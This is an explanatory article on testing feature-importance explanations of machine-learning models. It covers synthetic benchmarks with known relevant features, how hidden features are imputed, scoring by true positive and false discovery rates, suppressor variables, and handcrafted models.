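# Testing feature-importance explanations: datasets with known answers and the use of multiple imputation

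## Feature-importance explanations and why they are hard to check

A feature-importance explanation assigns each feature of a machine-learning model's input a score that measures how much one prediction depends on that feature. The features may be the columns of a patient's record, the words of a document or the pixels of an image. Researchers call the list of scores a feature-importance map or an attribution map; for images, where the scores form a picture, they often call it a saliency map or a heatmap. Developers use these maps to debug models, and institutions that assess credit, reoffending or clinical risk use them to justify a model's output to the people it affects.

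Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the inputs. The division applies only to that prediction, so a feature that decides one patient's result may have no effect on the next patient's. A high score for blood pressure means that the model's output depends on the blood-pressure column. It is not a causal claim about the world, so treating the patient's blood pressure may or may not affect the disease.

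Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, used four standard methods to explain one positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes. SHAP, which averages how much adding a feature changes the prediction over all possible orders of adding the features, gave glucose the largest positive score and body mass index (BMI) a negative one. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference input to the real one, gave both features positive scores. The two methods therefore disagreed about whether the patient's BMI pushed the same prediction towards diabetes or away from it.

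### From a map to a selection

An input with D features is a list x = (x1, …, xD). A selection, or mask, is a list z = (z1, …, zD) in which zi is 1 if feature i stays visible and 0 if it is hidden. The simplest way to turn a map into a selection is to keep the k features with the largest absolute scores. The selection rate is then k/D. If four features score 0.6, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 and k is 2, the selection is (1, 1, 0, 0).

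This throws away the signs and sizes of the scores, but those are hard to compare anyway. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not comparable as numbers. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model around the input and reports its coefficients, while SHAP's scores add up to a probability. The top-ranked features can be compared, and 21 of the 25 called them the most critical piece of information they take from a map.

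The k highest-scoring features are not always the best set of k features. If two columns record nearly the same measurement, both may score high enough to be selected, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Some methods therefore search directly for the k features that best preserve the prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat such selections as coarse importance maps, in which each feature is either important or not.

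Other methods train a network to select features. A selector takes x and outputs a selection, or the probability of each selection, and a predictor then predicts the label y from the selected features. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) average selections to get back to a map, so a feature that the selector keeps in 90 of 100 random selections gets a score of 0.9.

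### Why inspection cannot rank the methods

Conflicts like the one over BMI are common. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods. One of their measures is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two maps have in common. Another is rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the features identically, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and negative when the orders tend to be reversed.

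For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a practical version of SHAP, both scored patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. The 0.90 correlation is weak evidence that either explanation is right, since LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way and could share a fault. The team also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

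Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, gave an early reason not to choose between saliency maps by how sensible they look. They ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model or training data, and its pictures closely resembled the output of some saliency methods. When a map neatly outlines a bird, the outline may come from the photograph alone.

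An odd-looking map is no easier to interpret. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bird" and the map highlights the sky. The classifier may rely on the sky, or it may rely on the bird and the map may be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a viewer cannot tell these cases apart. They add that a map highlighting the bird is ambiguous too, because a flawed model and a flawed explanation method can together produce one. Their review sorts 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations into 41 groups of metrics, so researchers have many alternatives to visual inspection. But researchers have been slow to adopt them. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

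Some of the disagreement also involves no error. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) give a model whose output is 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x1 averages zero and x2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, the score of x1 is 0 if it measures what x1 adds when every other feature is unknown, because the two possible values of x2 cancel. The score is 3 if it measures what the prediction loses when x1 alone becomes unknown. Both scores are correct. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which map is correct, since the methods compute different quantities and choosing between them means choosing which quantity one wants. That seems right, but a method can also compute its own quantity inaccurately, or compute one that nobody needs. Detecting either fault requires a definite question and an answer obtained independently of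 the method being tested.

### Correct about the data or correct about the model

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two ground truths against which an explanation could be checked. The data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The model ground truth is the set of features that the trained model uses, whether or not they determine the label.

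If a patient simulator determines who has diabetes from glucose alone, and BMI merely tends to rise with glucose, the data ground truth is glucose. A network trained on the simulated records could still predict from BMI, with some loss of accuracy, and its model ground truth would then be BMI. A map that marks BMI would describe this network correctly, even though BMI does not determine who has diabetes in the simulator.

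Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on who will use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a rejected loan applicant with a cancer researcher. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model used, even if that model is a bad one. The researcher wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug, and any particular model is only a means to that end.

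The importance of features in a trained model can easily differ from their importance in the formula that generated its data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a small neural network trained on data from a known formula, where the importance scores derived from the formula disagreed with the decision surface that the network had learned. Anyone who checked an explanation of that network against the formula would mistake the network's departure from the formula for an error in the explanation.

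Models can also differ while the data stay the same. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations of models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two explanations had a rank correlation below 0.5. For one defendant whom both models rated high-risk, prior convictions had the most weight (38%) in a set of boosted decision trees, while age had the most (42%) in a logistic regression. The evidence that the models used different features is indirect, since it rests on SHAP scores, but such a difference is plausible because a tree model, unlike a linear model, can represent an interaction between two features.

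### What it means to hide a feature

Most methods rest on some version of the question "what would the model have predicted without this feature?" This question has no direct meaning for a typical network, which is a function f of exactly D numbers and has no output when given only D − 1. Setting the feature to zero does not remove it, because zero is also a value. It represents a black pixel in many image formats, and the average patient's value in a column rescaled to have mean zero.

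Covert and colleagues state that one needs a second function, F(x, z), that gives a prediction for every selection z, ignores the hidden values entirely, and agrees with f when nothing is hidden. The network determines F only when every feature is kept. With ten features, that leaves 1,023 other selections for which someone has to choose F. Covert and colleagues count fourteen ways of making this choice across 26 explanation methods. Some do not meet the conditions. For example, blurring part of an image does not hide it entirely, because large shapes such as mountains stay recognisable. Training a separate model for every subset of features avoids invented values, but the predictions then come from many different models and not from f.

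The usual solution is imputation, or filling the gap with a substitute value. A small invented example helps show how the main kinds differ. A predictor uses two features, glucose and BMI, both normally distributed and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.6. The predictor outputs 1, for diabetes, when the two values add up to more than 2, and 0 otherwise. One patient has a glucose value of 1.5 and a BMI of 1.0, which add up to 2.5, so the prediction is 1. If BMI is hidden, so that z = (1, 0), the output depends on whether the substitute for BMI exceeds 0.5.

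- Constant imputation replaces every hidden feature with one fixed value. With zero, the sum is 1.5 and the prediction falls to 0.
- Marginal imputation draws BMI from its overall distribution, ignoring the patient's glucose. About 31% of draws exceed 0.5.
- Conditional imputation draws BMI from its distribution among patients with this glucose value. The standard formula for correlated normal features puts the mean of that distribution at 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and its standard deviation at 0.8, so about 69% of draws exceed 0.5.

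Multiple imputation means taking several random draws, running the predictor on each completed input and averaging the predictions. The draws may be marginal or conditional. Five conditional draws of 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9 would give four positive predictions out of five, an average of 0.8; with thousands of draws, the average settles near 0.69. Using only the conditional mean, 0.9, gives a sum of 2.4 and a prediction of 1, which does not reflect the uncertainty about BMI.

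| Substitute for BMI | Prediction | Drop from the original prediction of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal, many draws | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Conditional, many draws | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Conditional mean, one value | 1 | 0 |

If we measure the importance of BMI as the drop in the prediction when we replace its value, the result for the same patient can range from decisive to irrelevant, depending on the replacement. Using a constant makes the result especially fragile, since any constant up to 0.5 gives one extreme and any higher constant gives the other. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) lists the choice of this constant, or baseline value, among the causes of misread attribution maps.

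Marginal and conditional draws differ because the features are correlated. With a correlation of zero, both would give 0.31, and Sarpong and Commey note that in general the two agree only when the features are independent. When features are correlated, marginal draws produce unlikely patients. They put BMI more than one standard deviation below average 16% of the time, but just under 1% of patients with this glucose value have a BMI that low. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault, because conditional draws can credit a feature the model never uses.

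### Scoring a selection against a known answer

If a trustworthy list of relevant features exists, three rates describe how well a selection matches it. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that are selected. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant features that are selected. The false discovery rate is the share of selected features that are irrelevant.

Suppose an input has ten features, four of them relevant, and a selection keeps three relevant features and two irrelevant ones. The true positive rate is 3/4, or 0.75. The false positive rate is 2/6, or 0.33, and the false discovery rate is 2/5, or 0.40. When a selector is random, Senetaire and colleagues draw 100 selections for each input and average each rate.

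Interpreting the rates requires knowing the selection rate. If a method must select five features when only four are relevant, at least one will be wrong, so even a perfect method would have a false discovery rate of 0.20 in this example. The false positive rate can also be low for an inaccurate method when there are many irrelevant features. In an image of 784 pixels with 80 relevant ones, a method that selects 80 pixels and gets half of them wrong has a false positive rate of under 6% but a false discovery rate of 50%.

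Researchers disagree about both things that such a test requires. One dispute is over where the list of relevant features should come from. Some researchers build it into artificial data, some derive it from the trained model, and others hold that such a list can't be obtained for real problems and look for tests that don't need one.

The other dispute is over how to hide a feature. Senetaire and colleagues, whose LEX framework covers methods that pair a selector with a predictor, argue for multiple imputation. The main alternative still replaces hidden features with a constant, but trains a surrogate predictor on randomly masked inputs so that it can predict from any subset of features. The dispute is partly about encoding, where the choice of features itself reveals the label.

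The two disputes overlap whenever the correct answer comes from the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the input as the drop in the prediction when they remove that part, so a poor way of removing it would distort both the correct answers and the maps being tested. They note that removing part of a real input usually means replacing it with an estimated value, which can leave artefacts or produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. They use synthetic data so that they can remove a part cleanly.

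## Building the known answer into the data

The most direct way to get a trustworthy list of relevant features is to create the data artificially. If a designer writes a formula that produces the labels using only x1 and x2, then the data ground truth is x1 and x2. The designer knows this without inferring it from a trained model or using an explanation method.

Real data don't come with a known answer of this kind, even when experts are available. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a collection of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on these images will learn to detect the cross. A human judge would reject a map that highlights the cross, even though the map correctly shows what the model uses. Someone who generates the images can leave the cross out, so that a successful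 model must have used the tumour.

A designer can also change one thing at a time. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (2022) recommends varying the number of irrelevant and correlated features to study how precise a method is. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, quote published results of this kind for INVASE, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. On one dataset with 11 features, INVASE found 99.8% of the relevant features, and 10.3% of its selections were wrong. With 89 noise columns added and the label formula unchanged, it found 66.3%, and 40.5% of its selections were wrong. A researcher can add noise columns to hospital records too, but without a known answer cannot tell which of the original columns should have been selected.

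These tests are most informative when a method fails. If a method cannot find the relevant columns among eleven when data is plentiful and the formula is simple, it deserves little trust on a patient's record. Success is weaker evidence, because real data may be difficult in ways the designer did not think of.

### The tabular sets S1 to S3

Three artificial tables recur in research on selectors. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call them S1, S2 and S3. Each row has 11 independent features, x1 to x11, all with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The label y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + f(x)) and 0 otherwise, where f is one of three functions:

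- f_A(x) = exp(x1·x2)
- f_B(x) = exp(x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4)
- f_C(x) = exp(−10·sin(0.2·x7) + |x8| + x9 + exp(−x10) − 2.4)

The sign of x11 decides which function applies to a row, and so which features a correct selection contains.

| Dataset | If x11 < 0 | If x11 ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | f_A: x1, x2, x11 (3 features) | f_B: x3 to x6, x11 (5 features) |
| S2 | f_A: x1, x2, x11 (3 features) | f_C: x7 to x10, x11 (5 features) |
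| S3 | f_B: x3 to x6, x11 (5 features) | f_C: x7 to x10, x11 (5 features) |

In a row of S1 with x11 = −0.5, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, f_A is e², or about 7.4, so the label is 1 with probability 0.12. Changing x3 would not change that probability. If x11 were 0.5 instead, the label would depend on x3 to x6 and not on x1 or x2.

None of the three functions contains x11, but it belongs in every correct selection because it determines which function applies. Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control-flow feature and suggest a clinical example. In patients with chest pain, heart imaging is the relevant evidence about the risk of death if the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that listed only the imaging results would omit the reason they matter. Selectors trained together with their predictor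 often leave out x11, a fault connected with encoding.

In f_A, neither feature predicts the label on its own. Given x1 alone, x2 is as likely to be positive as negative, so the probability of either label is exactly one half. A method that examines features one at a time will therefore miss both. f_B depends on how far the point (x3, x4, x5, x6) lies from zero, while f_C adds up four separate effects. The constants keep either label from dominating by offsetting the average of the other terms, which is 4 for the sum of four squared standard normal values in f_B and about 2.45 for |x8| + exp(−x10) in f_C.

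The labels are partly random even given all the features, which limits the accuracy any predictor can reach. For S1, the limit is about 73%, averaged over the feature distributions. A predictor that used the exact formula would be right on 63% of rows with x11 < 0 and 82% of the others. An accuracy of 71% on S1 is therefore close to the best possible.

Because the features in these tables are independent, an irrelevant feature cannot stand in for a relevant one, as BMI could for glucose in the simulated patients. The list of correct features is therefore unambiguous. Independence also makes marginal and conditional imputation of a hidden feature identical. Here both draw from the standard normal distribution, which does not have to be estimated. S1 to S3 can be used to test whether random draws work better than a constant under ideal conditions, but not to choose between marginal and conditional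 draws.

The correct answer also only lists the relevant features, without scoring their importance. Within the exponent of f_C, the terms for x7, x8, x9 and x10 have standard deviations of about 2.0, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.2. A method's true positive rate falls by the same amount whether it misses x7 or x8, even though x7 has a much larger influence.

### Where the tables came from

Senetaire and colleagues are only partly right to credit S1 to S3 to *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), which introduced L2X, a method that trains a selector to keep a fixed number of features. Chen, Song and colleagues used early forms of all three functions and designed a fourth dataset in which the relevant features differ from row to row. But their rows have ten features, and the switch is x1, which comes from one of two normal distributions centred on −3 and 3. They also give two opposite accounts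 of which features go with which side of the switch.

*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) attributes the version with eleven features to *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019). This version has six datasets, Syn1 to Syn6. The first three use one function each. Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 combine the same pairs of functions as S1, S2 and S3, with a switch on x11.

The formulas changed from paper to paper, most of all in the sine term. Chen, Song and colleagues print it as −100·sin(2·x1). With a coefficient that large, the sine determines nearly every label, and the three other features in the formula almost never matter, although the correct answer lists them as relevant. Sun and Wang, like the *Copula* paper, give −10·sin(2·x7) for the INVASE version, while Jethani and colleagues give −10·sin(0.2·x7). These last two terms set different tasks, because for nearly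 all values of x7 the one with 0.2 is almost the straight line −2·x7, whereas the one with 2 changes sign about every 1.6 units. *ProtoGate* (2023) differs even more, using the name Syn1 for a dataset with a switch in which x3 is relevant on both sides. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match, which a shared dataset name does not guarantee.

### Best possible and chance scores

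To compare methods fairly, Senetaire and colleagues make each one keep the same number of features, k, and repeat the experiment for every k from 2 to 9. The choice of k affects which scores are possible. Suppose a row has D features, of which r are relevant.

- A perfect method has a true positive rate of k/r if k is less than r, and 1 otherwise. Its false discovery rate is 0 until k exceeds r, and (k − r)/k after that.
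- A method that picks k features at random has an expected true positive rate of k/D. Its expected false discovery rate is (D − r)/D, whatever k is.

A method that keeps five features in S1 therefore has a false discovery rate of at least 40% in the rows where only three matter. It can be right in the other half of the rows, so the lowest possible average over the whole dataset is 20%. S2 has the same limits. In S3, five features always matter, so a perfect method that keeps five makes no mistakes. This makes S3 with k = 5 the cleanest of the three tests.

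| Features kept | Best TPR, S1 and S2 | Best FDR, S1 and S2 | Best TPR, S3 | Best FDR, S3 | TPR of random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 27% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| 7 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 29% | 64% |
| 9 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 44% | 82% |

TPR is the true positive rate and FDR is the false discovery rate. Random selection has an FDR of 64% in S1 and S2 and 55% in S3, in every row of the table. When nine features are kept, the best possible method's FDR is only about 8 points lower than that in S1 and 10 points lower in S3. A small difference between methods may then cover much of that gap, while the same difference at k = 5 would be minor.

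These limits apply only when k is fixed. INVASE penalises each selected feature instead of fixing their number, so in principle it can keep three features in one row and five in the next, and reach 100% and 0% in all three datasets. Comparing its false discovery rate on S1 with that of a method forced to keep five features would be unfair to that method. Senetaire and colleagues avoided the penalty in their main experiments because the same penalty leads to very different selection rates under different kinds of imputation.

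### Switching Panels

To create a harder problem than eleven independent columns, but one that still has a known answer, Senetaire and colleagues built images from two standard collections of small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (garments). Each image in their Switching Panels datasets shows a digit and a garment side by side, in random order. In SP-MNIST the label is the digit, and in SP-FashionMNIST it is the type of garment. Each panel measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the whole image has 1,568 pixels.

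The researchers pair the pictures at random, so the garment carries no information about which digit is next to it, and any garment pixels selected for SP-MNIST are errors. The lists for S1 to S3 contain only relevant features, but much of the digit's panel is black background, and part of a stroke may be enough to identify the digit. Senetaire and colleagues therefore call the panel a maximum-selection ground truth, meaning that every feature selected outside it counts as an error, but not every feature inside it is needed.

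The construction has a small gap, because garment pixels are strictly useless only when enough of the digit is visible, a condition that Senetaire and colleagues state. The panels are in random order, so the predictor has to determine which side holds the digit. If it receives only a few pixels on the left, which could belong to a digit or a sleeve, some pixels from a shoe on the right would help show that the digit is on the left.

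They also estimate how many pixels a good selection needs. On average, 19% of the pixels in an MNIST picture are lit, which is about 10% of the two-panel image. In FashionMNIST about half are lit, which is 25% of the two-panel image. These percentages are reasonable selection sizes for comparing methods, but they are not part of the known answer, because some lit pixels are redundant and some dark ones are informative. For example, a gap on the left distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

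At a selection rate of 10%, a method keeps 157 pixels. If it chooses them at random, half fall in each panel and the false discovery rate is 50%. A false discovery rate of 40% is therefore not much better than chance, although on S1 it could be the best possible result for a row. A perfect method has a false discovery rate of 0%, but the calculation treats all 784 pixels of the panel as relevant, so its true positive rate is only 157/784, or 20%, compared with 10% for random selection.

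When the selection rate is fixed and the panels are equal in size, the number of selected pixels in the correct panel determines the true positive, false positive and false discovery rates. Doing well on all three therefore counts as a single success.

A selector can also achieve a low false discovery rate without explaining anything. It would score 0% if it selected only the black corner of the digit's panel. Senetaire and colleagues report the predictor's accuracy alongside the rate, which usually exposes this problem because a black corner alone is not enough to identify the digit. Accuracy does not expose a selector that picks a different corner for each digit, because the choice of corner then encodes the digit for the predictor. Switching Panels can reveal this kind of encoding only when the selection includes pixels from the wrong panel.

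### CelebA Smile

The CelebA Smile dataset uses real photographs from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces with 40 labelled attributes and the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. The task is to predict whether the person is smiling. Senetaire and colleagues crop each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and draw a box, one mouth-length by two, centred between the corners of the mouth and tilted to match the mouth's angle. They score selections by whether the selected pixels fall inside the box.

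In Switching Panels, the researchers made the garment irrelevant by choosing it at random, but no such step made the rest of a celebrity's face irrelevant to the smile. A smile also raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so a classifier could reasonably use either, and a map that correctly marked the eyes would count as wrong. Senetaire and colleagues acknowledge that the box rests on a hypothesis about which pixels the model should use. They describe the box in two incompatible ways, as a minimal ground truth in the main text and as a maximum one in the appendix. A selection would have to cover a minimal ground truth but could extend beyond it, so pixels around the eyes would be acceptable under that description.

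Another difficulty is that the size of the box depends on the size of the mouth. At a selection rate of 10%, a method must select about 1,640 of the 16,384 pixels. A box of one by two mouth-lengths holds that many only if the mouth is at least 29 pixels long. If the mouth is smaller, even a method that selects every pixel in the box must also select some outside it. The size of the box also affects the false discovery rate of random selection. For a mouth 30 pixels long, the box covers 11% of the image, so random selection has a false discovery rate of 89%, compared with 50% in Switching Panels. A method with a rate of 50% would therefore do much better than chance for a mouth of this size, but no better than chance in Switching Panels.

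CelebA Smile is still useful as a plausibility check, since a method that selected mostly hair and background would be hard to defend. But when two methods both select mostly parts of the face, a slightly lower false discovery rate for one may mean only that it agrees more closely with the researchers' guess.

### Planted features in 2026

Like Switching Panels, recent datasets place a feature that carries the label in a location the designer records, within surroundings meant to carry no information about the label. Researchers had been writing new code in every study to do this for time series, such as heart recordings or sensor readings. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers a software package that does it in a standard way. Each series is a sum, x = n + f. The background n may be random noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern. The feature f differs between the classes and is zero outside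 a time window, which the package saves as the correct answer.

In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps of random noise. The package adds a single smooth bump to series of class 0 and a short burst of oscillation to series of class 1. The feature occupies a 30-step window at a random position, so a map cannot score well by always marking the same part of the series. The package's measures include relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of a map's total score that lies inside the window, and the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring step is inside it. A map that gives every step the same score has a relevance mass accuracy of 30%, so a result of 35% would be poor.

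Domeniconi and colleagues do something similar for images. They place one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty) on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, rotation and position are random, and some shapes are very small, which penalises methods that can only produce large blobs. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test scenes do not appear in training.

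The researchers score a map by its cosine similarity to the shape's true mask. The similarity is 1 when the two are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. For a map that gives every pixel the same importance, it is the square root of the share of the image that the shape covers. That is 0.1 for a shape covering 1% of the image and 0.5 for one covering 25%, so what counts as a good average depends on the size of the shapes.

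Cosine similarity also treats the whole shape as necessary, although the shape is a maximum-selection ground truth. A network might recognise triangles by their corners alone. A map that marked only the corners would be right about the network, but if the corners made up a quarter of the shape's pixels, its similarity to the full shape would be 0.5. Relevance mass accuracy avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the scores are spread within the correct region. It seems the better choice whenever the designer knows where the information is but not how much of it a model needs.

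A planted feature gives a known answer only if the rest of the series doesn't also reveal the label. Baer warns that generating the data can introduce unintended differences between the classes, which a model may use as a shortcut. For example, if the designer adds the feature and then rescales every series to the same overall variance, the class with the stronger feature ends up with weaker noise everywhere else. A model could then learn something about the class from steps outside the window, and a map that marked those steps would describe the model correctly but count as wrong against the saved answer.

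When no such shortcut exists, high accuracy is good evidence that a model uses the planted feature. The networks that Domeniconi and colleagues tested classified about 99% of the test images correctly, which they could not have done from backgrounds unrelated to the class. This inference is much weaker for S2 and S3, because their labels are partly random and the effect of x8 is so small that a network could ignore it and lose very little accuracy. A map that left out x8 would then describe the network correctly but be scored as wrong.

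## Taking the known answer from the model

We cannot tell from the formula behind S2 whether a particular network uses x8. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *XAI-Units* that correct answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the researcher also writes the model by hand. Their reason is the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. If those models use different features, no single list of correct features describes all of them.

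### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, so that x2 always equals x1, and the label is 1 when x1 is positive. One model outputs x1, another outputs x2, and a third outputs their average. All three are perfectly accurate and give the same output on every row the data can contain, so no test on held-out data could show which columns a model uses.

A designer who wrote the label formula with x1 would list x1 as the only relevant feature. If an explanation of the second model marks only x2, it is correct, but it has a true positive rate of 0 and a false discovery rate of 100% when scored against this list. Listing both columns doesn't help much, because a correct explanation of either single-column model would then miss half the list.

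To find out which columns a model uses, we have to give the two columns different values. If both values are 1.5 and we change x2 to 0, the three models output 1.5, 0 and 0.75. These outputs show which columns each model uses, but the changed input is unlike any in the training data. The outputs are still easy to interpret here because the models are simple formulas. A neural network may behave erratically on such an input, and the change in its output may then reflect how unusual the input is more than the importance of x2. Researchers who want to take the answer from the model must therefore either know its weights or make sure that such inputs occur in training.

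### Suppressor variables

In a second example, one feature contains no information about the label by itself, but the best model needs it. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the disturbance d is standard normal and independent of y. The features are x1 = y + d and x2 = d.

- A model that sees only x2 has to guess, and is right 50% of the time.
- A model that sees only x1 does best by predicting its sign, which is right 84% of the time.
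- The model x1 − x2 removes the disturbance and recovers y exactly.

If y = 1 and d = −3, for example, x1 is −2, which has the wrong sign, but subtracting d gives −2 − (−3) = 1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. The position paper *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

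The model ground truth for x1 − x2 includes both features. Haufe's group nevertheless holds that an explanation should not mark x2 as important. Their criterion, the statistical association property, allows a method to assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the label.

Most popular methods fail this criterion. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the methods' output on a more general version of the problem, in which the two features share correlated noise. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures the loss of performance. In the simple example, shuffling x2 lowers the accuracy of x1 − x2 from 100% to 76%. Keeping only the top-ranked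 features would not reliably exclude suppressors either, since the best model can give a suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output equals y, so x1 scores 1 and x2, which is independent of y, scores 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by fitting a linear model around one input and converting its weights in a similar way.

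Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, had already tested the problem on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels at the upper and lower left, and a disturbance affected pixels at the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore carried no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them. They then scored how well each method ranked class-related pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, Pattern and three related methods scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance scored around 0.6.

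These scores depend on whether the criterion is sound. The classifiers did put weight on the upper right, so a method that marked it described them accurately. Wilming and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the associated features, so one of their two measures penalises missed features less than false ones. They make no similar allowance for a model that uses an unassociated feature.

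### Whether an explanation should mark x2

Haufe and colleagues defend the criterion by pointing to how people use explanations. A doctor who sees that age was important may conclude that the disease is more common at certain ages. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute may suspect discrimination, although the model may be using it to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

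They also question whether the model "uses" a suppressor at all. If d rises by 1 in the real world, x1 and x2 both rise by 1 and the model's output, x1 − x2, stays the same. But if someone edits only the x2 column, the output changes. The disagreement is largely about which of these changes an explanation should describe.

Their argument shows that people can easily misread a mark on x2, but not that the mark is false. They concede that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses so they can remove the rest. An explanation that left out x2 would serve this developer badly, since removing x2 lowers the accuracy from 100% to 84%. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can meet all these needs. This seems right, and it weakens the case for a single criterion.

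Another problem with the criterion is that it considers features one at a time. In the rows of S1 where the label depends on x1·x2, neither feature predicts anything alone, so the criterion would forbid marking either. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features individually is not enough and propose a method that considers them together but uses causal knowledge to exclude misleading associations.

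In Martin and Haufe's example, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A healthy patient who ate 120 grams and a diabetic patient who ate 20 would both be expected to have a reading of 133. Ordinary Shapley values, the scores that SHAP approximates, therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower probability of diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead calculate how much knowing the breakfast would help predict diabetes if someone had set the glucose level artificially. It would not help, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which is available for an invented example but rarely for real data.

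The group's latest experiment is harder to dismiss as a disagreement over definitions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similarly watermarked pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

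The maps barely reflected this difference. Across five attribution methods, the share of importance in the watermarked area depended mostly on whether the test picture had a watermark, which explained over 45% of the variation. Whether the watermark had been a clue to the class in training explained at most 3%. Some importance there may be justified even for networks that never saw a watermark in training, because their AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test pictures had one. But the maps looked nearly the same for networks that used the watermark very differently, so they are a poor guide to either ground truth.

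### Writing the model by hand

A researcher who sets a network's weights directly knows exactly what it computes. Lee and colleagues' software package, XAI-Units, works like unit tests in programming, where each test checks one behaviour. For most of its tabular tests, the package provides a small handcrafted network that performs a known calculation exactly, along with matching data and the scores a correct explanation should give. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same data to see how far the results hold for them.

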